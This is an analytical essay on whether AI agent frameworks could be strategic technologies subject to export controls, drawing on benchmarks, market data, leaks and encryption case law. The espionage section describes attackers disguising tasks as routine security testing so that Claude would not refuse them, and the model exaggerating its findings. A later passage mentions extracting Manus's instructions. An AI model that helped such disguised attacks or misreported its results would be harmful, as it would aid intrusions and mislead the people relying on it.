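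In Starace's results for the harder questions, Opus gained more than Haiku from planner-actor-rater whether spoiled attempts are counted as wrong or left out. The improvement over ReAct was 14 points for Opus and 11 for Haiku if they count as wrong, and 28 and 19 if they are left out. But GPT-5.5, which had the highest ReAct score of all five models, gained only 2 points. The study therefore refutes the rule that better models always need frameworks less, but it doesn't support the reverse rule.

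A more serious problem with the evidence against absorption is that Starace and Hu's team both ran their models with extended reasoning switched off. Without it, a model has less chance to plan before acting, so a framework with a planning stage replaces a feature that most users would leave on. The gains might well be smaller in normal use.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a command-line environment, avoids that restriction because developers submit their own best settings. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on its leaderboard with results in at least three frameworks. The median gap between a model's best and worst framework was 13.6 points. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 in Claude Code and 76.4 in another framework, Meta-Harness. However, *TransHarness* (2026) points out that an automatic search produced Meta-Harness using the same tasks on which it was scored, so some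 of the 18-point difference may not carry over to other work.

Even large gaps between frameworks on this leaderboard did not last long. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7 in the Terminus 2 framework and 78.4 in SageAgent, but the later GPT-5.5 scored 82.2 in OpenAI's standard Codex. A Codex user who only switched to the newer model therefore scored higher than GPT-5.3-Codex did in its best specialised framework.

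### Frameworks that improve themselves

If a framework becomes outdated quickly, the ability to build a new one may matter more than the existing code. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. Their system starts with a framework that has a single shell tool and improves it without changing the model. It can edit seven kinds of component, each kept in its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's actions), skills, settings for helper agents, and long-term memory.

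In each round, an agent attempts all 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks at least twice. A second agent reads the records and reports why each task failed or succeeded. A third agent edits the framework and must predict which tasks each edit will fix or break. After the next round, the system compares those predictions with the results and reverses edits that didn't work. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent in Codex.

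The team then put each kind of change into the starting framework on its own:

| Change | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory only | 75.3 | +5.6 |
| Tools only | 73.0 | +3.3 |
| Middleware only | 71.9 | +2.2 |
| System prompt only | 67.4 | −2.3 |
| Full evolved framework | 77.0 | +7.3 |

The memory consisted of twelve short lessons about cases that agents tend to get wrong. On the hardest tasks, the memory alone did better than the full framework, because several components made the agent repeat the same checks and use up its turns. The separate gains from the three useful components add up to 11.1 points, but together they gained only 7.3.

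Lin and colleagues next ran the finished framework, without further changes, on models from three other families:

| Model | Starting framework | Evolved framework | Gain (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 69.7 | 77.0 | +7.3 (24%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7 | 61.8 | +10.1 (21%) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2 | 62.5 | +6.3 (14%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36.5 | 41.6 | +5.1 (8%) |

This is the best evidence that a gain can come from the framework, since one set of files helped models from four families. But the gain with GPT-5.4 fell from 7.3 points at high reasoning to 2.3 at medium or very high, because the system had fitted its time and step limits to the high setting. On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved framework scored 75.6 and the starting one 75.2, a difference of two tasks in 500, though the evolved one used 12 per cent fewer tokens. The 7.3-point gain is probably somewhat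 inflated too, because the team picked the best of ten versions using scores on the same tasks used to tune them.

Other automatic systems raise similar doubts. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a framework on 50 coding tasks and raised GPT-5.4's score on 450 others from 51.6 to 60.4 per cent, so the gain carried over to new tasks of the same kind. Yet Guo's table lists GPT-5.4 at 78.2 per cent in mini-SWE-agent on what appears to be the same benchmark, though perhaps with more reasoning. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) warns that some such gains come from reformatting answers that were already correct, and that an optimised framework can leave an agent less able to solve the harder problems.

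For export control, the 32 hours may be the most important number in Lin's study. A developer who can rebuild a framework for each new model doesn't need any one version to last, but a foreign buyer who gets only the finished files may see them lose much of their value with the next model.

### Small models

Models small enough to run on a laptop have absorbed the least of what frameworks do. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a framework for models with one to nine billion weights and compares it with three open-source frameworks. The comparison ran four models on 18 tasks in each framework, 288 runs in all, and scored the files that the agents produced. Mingbird averaged 0.886 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. The smallest model, with about two billion weights, scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best alternative.

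Most failures in the other frameworks had little to do with task difficulty. In 53 of its 54 runs there, the smallest model stopped within two minutes, although the limit was at least ninety. Small models also mark a task as done when the file doesn't exist, so Mingbird inspects the working folder and rejects false completions. In a separate experiment on 18 new tasks, a set of such checks raised the average score by 0.152 (95 per cent interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the prompt did not close the gap, so software had to enforce it.

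Wang and Huang wrote the framework, the tasks and the scoring. They also ran everything on Windows, while the rival systems expect large cloud models and Unix commands. A neutral comparison would probably find a smaller advantage, but probably still some, because others report large effects in this range. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six open-source frameworks in which one lightweight model's score on SWE-bench Verified tasks varied by up to 44 points. On the same benchmark, Opus 4.5's score differed by less than one point between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands.

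So a buyer limited to small models has the most to gain from a good framework. But the result is still a small model doing office tasks more reliably, and whether that deserves protection depends on premise 3.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Runs with very many agents need separate treatment, because no single model can take over the work of running thousands of copies of itself. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time.

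OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents found the proof. Staff divided agents into groups and gave them different versions of several famous problems. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe flow without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and passed these on. Partway through, they switched to a better-trained version of the model. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

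OpenAI's other work in mathematics doesn't settle how much this orchestration helped. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that each solve a long-standing open problem or make substantial progress on one. OpenAI selected those ten for publication, whereas the September effort aimed at a short list of famous problems, so the two are hard to compare.

Developers can also write orchestration into a prompt. When OpenAI released the prompt behind another proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was "scaffolding" to make the model put in enough effort.

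A proper test would hold the model and the number of tokens T fixed and change only the coordination:

S(m, coordinated, T) − S(m, separate, T)

OpenAI has not published a run of 10,000 separate agents, and the number of agents alone could explain much of the result. If each separate agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a proof, the probability that at least one of 10,000 would succeed is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or about 0.99. Proof-checking software could then pick out the correct proof.

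The figures OpenAI did publish suggest fairly light coordination. The agents on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents worked throughout, each sent about three messages an hour. A few messages may still have been decisive. The Euler solution was very likely useful, but it was people who chose to pass it on.

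The computing power is easier to price. Willison calculated that the whole effort's 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). One agent working at the run's average speed would have needed about a century to write as much. Orchestration cut that to 88 hours, but only for an owner of the unreleased model who could also pay for the computing. A foreign buyer of the orchestration software alone would have neither the model nor the computing power, and American controls already restrict the chips.

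## What would make a framework a strategic technology

Premise 3 is that the capability that frameworks add matters to security or national power. An official who calls a technology strategic may mean that it can cause serious harm in the wrong hands, that it gives its owner a lasting economic or military lead, or that other countries depend on it and are therefore open to pressure. A framework could be strategic in only one of these senses, and each calls for a different policy.

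### Harm, advantage and dependence

If the concern is harm, the government should keep the technology from dangerous users wherever they live. An export licence does only part of this, because it doesn't apply to a criminal group at home. It also restricts harmless buyers abroad. Identity checks and monitoring by the supplier would cover dangerous users in both places.

If the aim is to keep an advantage over other countries, the know-how has to stay in the country. A foreign purchase of the company that develops the framework may matter more than foreign access to its code, since the buyer also gets the engineers.

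If a technology is strategic because others depend on it, it calls for almost the opposite policy. A country gains leverage by selling the technology widely while keeping the power to stop supplying it, and customers who are always refused a licence don't come to depend on it.

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula for deciding which technologies deserve this kind of attention from a government:

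strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or cost to the country that the firms or military services making the decisions don't take into account, so the government may need to act. Nationalization is the degree to which the externality favours one country over its rivals. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a technology that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but it fails on externality because most countries can easily make or buy something like it. Publications in basic science fail on nationalization because rivals can read them too.

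Like basic science, published framework code can be very useful to people who had no part in writing it, but those people may live anywhere. A private framework could be more strategic if its owner has something that rivals can't soon reproduce.

The formula measures advantage and dependence better than it measures harm. For example, a weapon that every country can make would score close to zero, even though a government may still have good reason to keep it from terrorists.

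### The 2025 espionage campaign

The campaign that state-linked operators ran with Claude Code in 2025 shows that a general coding agent can do serious harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what the model and the operators' own framework each contributed.

The model supplied the technical skill. It looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, exploited some of them and sorted the stolen data by value. The attackers' framework divided each operation into small jobs for separate agents, recorded their progress, moved the operation from one stage to the next and combined the results. People chose the targets and approved the most serious steps.

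The framework also helped hide the purpose of the work. Each job looked like routine security testing, and the operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms. The model would probably have refused if they had described the whole campaign honestly. Benchmarks don't measure this contribution because their tasks don't need to be disguised.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions among the campaign's roughly thirty targets. The model exaggerated, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its findings.

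Anthropic describes the attackers' custom software as "integration rather than novel capabilities". The company stopped the campaign by banning the accounts. The attackers presumably still had their framework afterwards, but it was of little use to them without another capable model.

As with capability, the case for a licence requirement depends on how much more harm an attacker could do with the imported framework than with the best one available without a licence. This group had built its own framework, so the difference was probably close to zero. It might be larger for less skilled groups, which Anthropic expects to be able to mount similar attacks. But those groups can also download orchestration code, and a supplier who can close their accounts can stop them more directly. The campaign shows that a complete agent can do enough harm to count as strategic, but it gives much less reason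 to require a licence for the framework alone.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Software that finds security flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software for the final, and repaired 43. The average cost was about $152 per task.

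The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18. Helen Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which helped report them, writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers eventually reproduced 27 issues, some of which turned out not to be security problems.

DARPA wanted defenders everywhere to use the systems. The contest rules required teams that accepted prize money to publish their software, according to *What's in the SOSS?*, a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation. DARPA has confirmed that all seven systems are now open source. So the US government paid for some of the frameworks that come closest to being dangerous in themselves and required their makers to publish them.

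Later results support that decision. Woeste reports that one team, FuzzingBrain, later found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of these and repaired 36. The winner, Team Atlanta, found another 25 flaws in 16 projects.

AI systems still find flaws more reliably than they repair them. In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (2026), Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation describes a manual review of 630 AI-written repairs, of which 20 to 40 per cent were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test. A system can confirm many flaws by crashing the program, but confirming a repair may require a human reviewer. This favours attackers somewhat, although they still need to do more work to turn a crash into a working attack. The balance may change as users put stronger models into the same published frameworks.

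A rule based on harm would not easily separate these systems from ordinary coding agents. In *SoK*, a study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two simpler agents the same 2025 model and a demonstration of each flaw. Claude Code, which was not specially prepared for security work, correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws, and a minimal agent designed for security repairs correctly repaired 31.

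### Whether any framework company holds a lasting lead

The market for coding agents offers some evidence of a lead. JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that the share using Claude Code at work rose from 18 per cent in January to 39 per cent in May–July. Claude Code was nearly twice as popular as the next tool. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) credits Claude Code with 83 per cent of the agent-made contributions it could identify on public GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. That figure probably overstates the lead, because contributions are counted in different units for different agents.

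Investors also value such companies highly. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, a coding tool that began as a framework for other companies' models. Cursor's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to about $4 billion in a year, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Constantin argues in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (2026) that value is moving from the model to the software around it.

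But the leaders keep changing. GitHub Copilot, which led the market for years, fell from 29 to 21 per cent in a year in JetBrains' survey. Cursor was level with Claude Code in January but had dropped to 12 per cent by the summer, while OpenAI's Codex rose from 3 to 16 per cent. By October, Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* described OpenAI as close behind Anthropic by some measures. JetBrains sells a competing agent, so its survey calls for some caution, although it put JetBrains' own product at only about 9 per cent.

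Claude Code's popularity is also weak evidence about its framework, because people who choose it usually want Anthropic's models as well. Cursor's managers seem to have decided that the model mattered more than the framework. CafeF's *Khốc liệt cuộc chiến AI Coding*, a Vietnamese article based on reporting by Forbes, describes a staff meeting in January 2026 where they made building the best coding model the company's top priority. Over the holidays, employees had tried Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and seen that programmers might soon stop reviewing each line of code, which Cursor had designed its editor for.

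Even if one American company kept a stable lead over another, the United States would gain an advantage over China only if Chinese developers lacked a comparable framework. But they can already run Chinese models in OpenCode, the open-source agent that 7 per cent of developers in the survey use.

A lead in agent frameworks could last if it grew with use. Ding and Dafoe call this the cumulative logic, in which early success creates barriers for later entrants. A company with millions of users may collect records of where its agents fail and use them to improve its products. Some of the improvement would be in the framework, but much of it would come from training the next model, where controls on weights already apply.

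The AI Cyber Challenge gives better evidence of what is hard to copy. Each finalist had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for model use, and their systems ran for 143 hours without human intervention. Final scores ranged from 9.6 to 392.8. Team Atlanta scored almost 80 per cent more than the runner-up, largely because its software kept working after close rivals' had stopped. It also spent the largest share of its budget, so reliability wasn't its only strength. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, deliberately avoided the most powerful reasoning models.

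Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Such reliability takes skill and testing, and copying the code doesn't always transfer it. Many of the published systems were hard to reuse because they depended on the contest's infrastructure, but Team Atlanta then built an open framework, OSS-CRS, that lets different systems run on ordinary computers. The Open Source Security Foundation adopted it in April 2026, eight months after the final. FuzzingBrain's fourth-placed system also suggests that the barriers to building one may not be high, since AI wrote more than 90 per cent of its code.

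Barriers to imitation did last for stealth fighters. Ding and Dafoe cite research arguing that the knowledge needed to build them is now held by whole organisations, so a rival can't get it by buying a licence, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. If the best frameworks depended on this kind of knowledge, a government would have little need to control the files. At the other extreme, a rival would need only the files, and would catch up as soon as someone published an equivalent. The case for controlling a framework as a source of advantage is strongest between these extremes, where private code would save a rival years of work, but the turnover in coding agents suggests it would save months.

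### How easily users can switch

A supplier can pressure its customers only if leaving would be worse for them than giving in. In 2026, Cursor sought large price increases from several customers. One consulting firm had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences, and Constantin reports that Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million at renewal for the same usage. The firm refused and settled at $250,000. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva faced fivefold increases, and Sanofi's digital chief said the company might leave because Claude Code offered a better deal.

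Customers can bargain like this because they have alternatives. Some companies have moved to open-source frameworks, which Constantin credits with cutting AI coding bills by as much as 97 per cent, presumably in the most favourable case. JetBrains' code editors can run Claude's agent, Codex, Copilot and OpenCode in the same chat window, so a programmer can change frameworks without changing editors. Switching still takes work, such as moving saved instructions, reconnecting private tools and retraining staff, and it would take more for a bank or hospital that has built an agent into its daily operations.

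The consulting firm's other bills suggest that its dependence is on the model provider. It expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2025.

Model suppliers have also put direct pressure on framework companies. In August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the tool and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it didn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. Anthropic had restricted another coding tool, Windsurf, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it.

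Even this pressure had limits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic promised Cursor more capacity. Users could also connect through their own OpenAI accounts or another cloud company, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. A user who can choose among several frameworks is even harder to pressure than a framework company with several model suppliers. Nobody can cut off users' access to the AI Cyber Challenge systems, because every user can keep a copy.

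### Military planning

A military planning system is a better candidate for a strategic technology than a coding agent or a bug-finding system. Suppose an army uses agents to draft plans for an operation, check them against fuel and ammunition, and revise them as reports arrive. The system could do great harm, but only if the army using it has the forces to carry out the plans. A foreign buyer would also have to replace the data, the maps and much of the procedure.

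The history of radar suggests that the advantage would come mainly from fitting such a system into an organisation. Ding and Dafoe recount that Germany had an early lead over Britain in radar, but its navy didn't share its work with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters took off to meet it. Britain had less advanced radar, but connected it to a system of standard reports that showed commanders where enemy aircraft were heading. A planning framework plays a similar role to that reporting system, so it could matter a great deal to the army that built it and much less to one that received only the code.

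Dependence is also more plausible here than in the coding market. An ally that trains its officers on an American planning system and connects its own data to it can't switch quickly. The political scientist Jonathan Caverley, whom Ding and Dafoe cite, compares American control over the integration of weapons systems to Microsoft's control of Windows, because each new customer makes the system more valuable to the others. A government that wanted this kind of influence would encourage exports to allies and keep control of updates.

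The strongest reason to restrict such a system is that its prompts and rules might reveal how an army fights, what losses it considers acceptable and where its supplies run short. China's October 2026 draft would ban exports of high-performance agents used in defence, core government systems and critical infrastructure, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin. Such a rule depends on where people use the agent, and it could be justified even if the underlying framework were ordinary.

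### Property and security in China's draft

Outside observers have read all three meanings of "strategic" into the Chinese draft. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) divides the draft's AI controls by motive. It puts large models, chip design and computing clusters mainly under protecting intellectual property, and training data and cyber capabilities mainly under state security. It puts agents between the two, along with tools that detect AI-generated content. ChinaTalk adds that Xi Jinping doesn't treat the two motives as separate, since he argued in a 2020 speech that protecting intellectual property also protects national security.

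The commerce ministry's public explanation is mostly about harm. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warns that malicious groups could use some of the technologies to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times thinks the concern is advantage, because the draft covers industries in which China has a growing edge. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* similarly takes the order against Meta's purchase of Manus as a sign that Beijing considers the agent industry strategically sensitive. Other countries' dependence on China also seems relevant, because in recent years the catalogue has mainly listed technologies, such as rare-earth processing, where China's dominance of production gives it leverage over them.

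The proposed exemptions offer some evidence for choosing between these readings. The ministry would leave published technology uncontrolled, although a malicious group could download it. That fits badly with a fear of misuse, but no licence could recall published code. The ministry would also let foreign customers use restricted models online, which fits all three motives because the supplier keeps the technology, the customers may come to rely on the service, and the supplier can close the account of anyone who misuses it.

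## Whether a framework can be kept from rivals

Premise 4 is that a licence requirement could keep the capability from rivals. Such a requirement can stop a company from selling its framework to a foreign buyer, but the buyer may be able to download an equivalent, copy a leaked version or build one. All three are quick for general coding agents. They may take much longer for a system that has never left its owner's servers, and the best case for requiring a licence depends on that delay.

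### Copying weights and copying frameworks

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. The file that exposed the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code in March 2026 was 59.8 megabytes, according to TechSpot. At 100 megabits per second, copying the weights would take 31 hours and copying the Claude Code file about five seconds. A security team has a fair chance of noticing a 31-hour transfer out of a data centre.

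Companies also distribute frameworks differently from model weights. A company can keep its weights private by running the model on its own servers. But a coding agent has to work on the customer's files, so Anthropic ships Claude Code to every user's computer, in a scrambled form that the computer can run but people can hardly read.

| | Weights of a leading model | Agent framework |
|---|---|---|
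| Size | A terabyte or more | From about 100 lines of code to over a million |
| Effort to recreate | Months of training on thousands of advanced chips | Hours for a basic version, months for a full product |
| Hardware needed to run it | Many advanced chips | A laptop and access to a model |
| Usual way out | Deliberate release, or theft from a guarded server | Deliberate release, or a packaging mistake |
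| Worth of a copy after a year | The same ability as before | Whatever lead it still has over free frameworks |

The last row matters because a framework can lose its lead even when its code works as well as before. Anthropic's 4-point lead disappeared this way when Opus 4.7 arrived.

Suppose a company has a framework that no one else can match. Even a perfectly enforced licence requirement would protect its lead only for a time L:

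L = min(t_leak, t_rebuild, t_public, t_obsolete)

An export control on a framework works only until the code leaks, a rival builds an equivalent, someone publishes one, or newer models make the framework unnecessary, whichever comes first. Rivals need a long time to build equivalent weights because training takes chips that American rules already restrict, a bottleneck that framework developers don't face.

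### How much of the design is already public

Most of what a rival would want to know about coding agents is in public repositories, including the code of ten of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) covers thirteen open-source agents and ties each observation to an exact version of the code so that readers can check it. Its main finding is that the agents mix a few basic loops in different proportions rather than falling into separate types, so a rival has no hidden architecture to discover. The loops include alternating reasoning with action, and writing code, testing it and repairing it.

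Barbaste's team also published guidance for building a framework. They catalogue 29 recurring design patterns, make 18 recommendations and print a minimal framework of about 90 lines of Python. The program gives the model a command line and functions to read, write and edit files. It loads instruction files from the project's folders, summarises the conversation when it gets too long, and stops after 50 turns or five dollars of spending. It has no sandbox or orchestration. The team conjectures, but has not tested, that a leading model would score about as well in this program as in mini-SWE-agent.

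Companies quickly copy features from one another's agents. Barbaste and colleagues compared April and July 2026 versions of eight agents. Over that quarter, OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks (points at which a user's own script can intervene) and added an importer for Claude Code sessions and settings. Two of the four agents made by model companies had read-only planning modes in April, and all four had them by July. Comments in the source code of Hermes, an open-source agent, credit four other projects for particular techniques. The researchers put the half-life of a distinctive feature at weeks.

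Chinese companies take part in this exchange. Alibaba's Qwen Code is a fork, or modified copy, of Google's Gemini CLI, adapted to Alibaba's models. Moonshot AI and ByteDance also publish agents. Google's move to the closed Antigravity CLI lets it keep later work private, but anyone may still modify and redistribute the versions of Gemini CLI it had already published.

Open frameworks have a large audience. By July 2026, five months after its release, Hermes had about 212,000 stars (bookmarks by users) on GitHub, and OpenCode had about 184,000. Cline, which runs inside code editors, had more than five million installations. Stars measure curiosity more than use, but they show how many people know where to find the code. Open frameworks can also be the base of a larger system. OpenClaw connects to more than 20 messaging services and passes coding jobs to other agents, and OpenHands can run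 Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI interchangeably. A foreign company that builds on either one can replace a restricted agent without rebuilding the rest of its system.

### What rivals gained from the Claude Code leak

Claude Code was the only one of the eleven agents without published source code, but its code leaked at the end of March 2026, when Anthropic released version 2.1.88 with an internal debugging file still inside. Readers could use the file to recover about 512,000 lines of the original code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, noticed the file and posted a link. *Inside Claude Code* reports that users had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed the package. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, adds that the leak didn't include the model's weights, and that an early version of Claude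 Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

Anthropic tried to contain the leak with copyright law. It had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that the company then quickly narrowed its claims to just under a hundred. By that time, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the program's core in another language, Python. Jin published the result as Claw Code, which collected about 100,000 stars within days. The legal commentary *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* leaves open whether copyright covers code written by an AI and whether such a rewrite infringes it.

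Claw Code shows that someone who can read a framework's source can reproduce its design almost at once, but not that the copy works as well as the original. Jin rewrote only the core architecture, a small part of half a million lines, and the copy's GitHub stars don't measure how many tasks it completes.

Commentators disagreed about the damage. VentureBeat (2026) called the leak a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) said the leak would give competitors a free engineering education but would not sink the company. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, so Axios considered the product plans the main news. The code contained switches for dozens of finished but unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle and a function that reviews past sessions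 for lessons.

Later events fit the milder view better. Claude Code's share in JetBrains' survey more than doubled between January and the summer, and the leak happened in between. Anthropic's new models may have attracted those users, so the growth doesn't prove that the leak did no harm. Codex also grew, and its engineers may have learned something from the leaked code. But the imitation that Barbaste's team documented didn't require a leak, because Anthropic describes Claude Code's hooks in public documentation and the program saves sessions and settings on the user's own disk.

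The leak may have mattered more for security. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal interfaces and processes could help skilled attackers work around its safeguards. That would be a reason to require better protection of the code within the country, where an export licence has no effect.

A hosted product reveals less of its framework. In March 2025, a user of Manus asked the agent for the code running in its sandbox and received it. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reports that the user found 29 tools, an Anthropic model and an open-source program for controlling a browser. Yichao Ji, Manus' chief scientist, confirmed the basic design and said that the product wouldn't exist without open source. But the exposed code only received commands. Separate agents handled planning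 and knowledge, and the agent that communicated with users had no access to how they worked. When users tricked it into revealing its instructions, most of what it produced was fabricated.

A group of open-source developers imitated Manus anyway. In their description of OpenManus, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, they write that they released a prototype within three hours, and they call it a simple implementation. Star History's *FoundationAgents/OpenManus* listed 55,800 GitHub stars for it in April 2026, but no new code that week. Meta still considered Manus worth buying when a free imitation was available.

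### What a copy leaves out

A rival with a perfect copy of the code would still lack several things that make the product work. Codex's source is public, for example, but OpenAI sends the instructions and tool settings for each model from its own servers. The company can retune them the day it releases a new model, without users having to update the program. Someone who runs the published code with another company's model has to do that tuning themselves.

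A copy also goes out of date quickly. Codex grew from 621,000 to about 1.1 million lines between April and July 2026, so a rival with the April version would have had little more than half of the July code. Claude Code had gone from version 2.1.88 to 2.1.206 by July. Barbaste's team, which had only the March source, warns that the product has changed considerably since.

To keep improving a copied framework, a rival needs to know which changes help. Even Lin's automatic system depended on a set of tasks with reliable tests. Companies build larger private sets from the failures their users run into. They also experiment on live users, as Mistral, the French AI company, does to test different versions of its agent's instructions. A newcomer with few users will take longer to learn which changes help.

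A framework's source code shows which ideas survived, but usually not which ones failed or why. An engineer who knows can save a new team months of repeating the same experiments. A rival that copies the program on a user's laptop also doesn't get what a hosted service depends on, which includes isolated machines for each customer, contracts for computing power and people to keep the service running. Anthropic, for example, sells agents that run on its own servers, and Mistral lets users move a session from a laptop to its hosted system.

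These assets are the more promising target for controls because a rival can't download them. But a control-list entry for framework code wouldn't cover them. The rule would also have to include unpublished know-how, which employees can take with them when they leave the company.

### Encryption code in court

The United States has tried before to license the export of software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s it treated encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted an encryption method called Snuffle to the department. LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* recounts that he had described it in a scientific paper, in C programs and in plain English instructions. Bernstein sued after the department required a licence to export the programs, which included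 putting them on the internet.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1997, in what the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* still describes as the leading case on encryption and free speech. A federal appeals court agreed, two to one, in 1999. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* explains the majority's reasoning that source code is a form of expression, so requiring a licence to publish it is a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow. The ruling still left room for licensing. The judges objected to a scheme that gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline for decisions and lacked proper court review, and the government could have written one without those faults.

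The dissenting judge regarded source code mainly as a tool for operating computers. According to Internet Library, one of the two judges in the majority saw merit in this view and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case, but it never did. According to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place, so the ruling for Bernstein is no longer binding law.

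Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. Officials let him export a printed book chapter that contained code, but said he would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the rules.

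By then the government had largely given up trying to control encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000) allowed companies to export any encryption product to private users abroad, and retail products to governments too. For two more decades, people who published encryption source code had to email the government its location. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* describes how that requirement ended for most code. The requirement still applies to "non-standard cryptography", which generally means unpublished or proprietary methods.

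The government has never accepted that it was restricting speech. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still states that the rules control encryption software because it can encrypt, not because of any information it conveys. An official could defend a framework rule in the same way, since a framework also performs functions when it runs. But much of a framework is ordinary English. Nine of the eleven agents that Barbaste's team studied load "skills", which are folders of written instructions, and the most useful part of Lin's evolved framework was a set of twelve short lessons. A court that accepts C code as expression would probably accept written advice more readily.

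Bernstein and Junger both wanted to publish their code. A company that wants to sell secret code to one foreign customer has a much weaker claim that a licence requirement restricts its speech. The free-speech objection is therefore serious for controls on open frameworks and fairly minor for controls on private ones.

### The exclusion for published software

The American exemption covers unclassified software that the public can obtain and freely pass on, and China's October draft has a similar one. According to eCFR, an owner can meet the condition by posting the software online or by making it available through a subscription that anyone can buy, a public library or an open conference. The exemption also covers algorithms and other material that an author intends to publish and sends to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers for that purpose. BIS lets owners of encryption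 source code charge royalties on commercial products built with it.

A company can therefore take its own framework outside the controls by publishing it. If the government listed frameworks and kept this exclusion, the rule would apply only to companies that keep their code secret. That makes some sense, because secret code is the only code a licence could still protect. But it would also give companies a reason to publish code they might otherwise have kept private.

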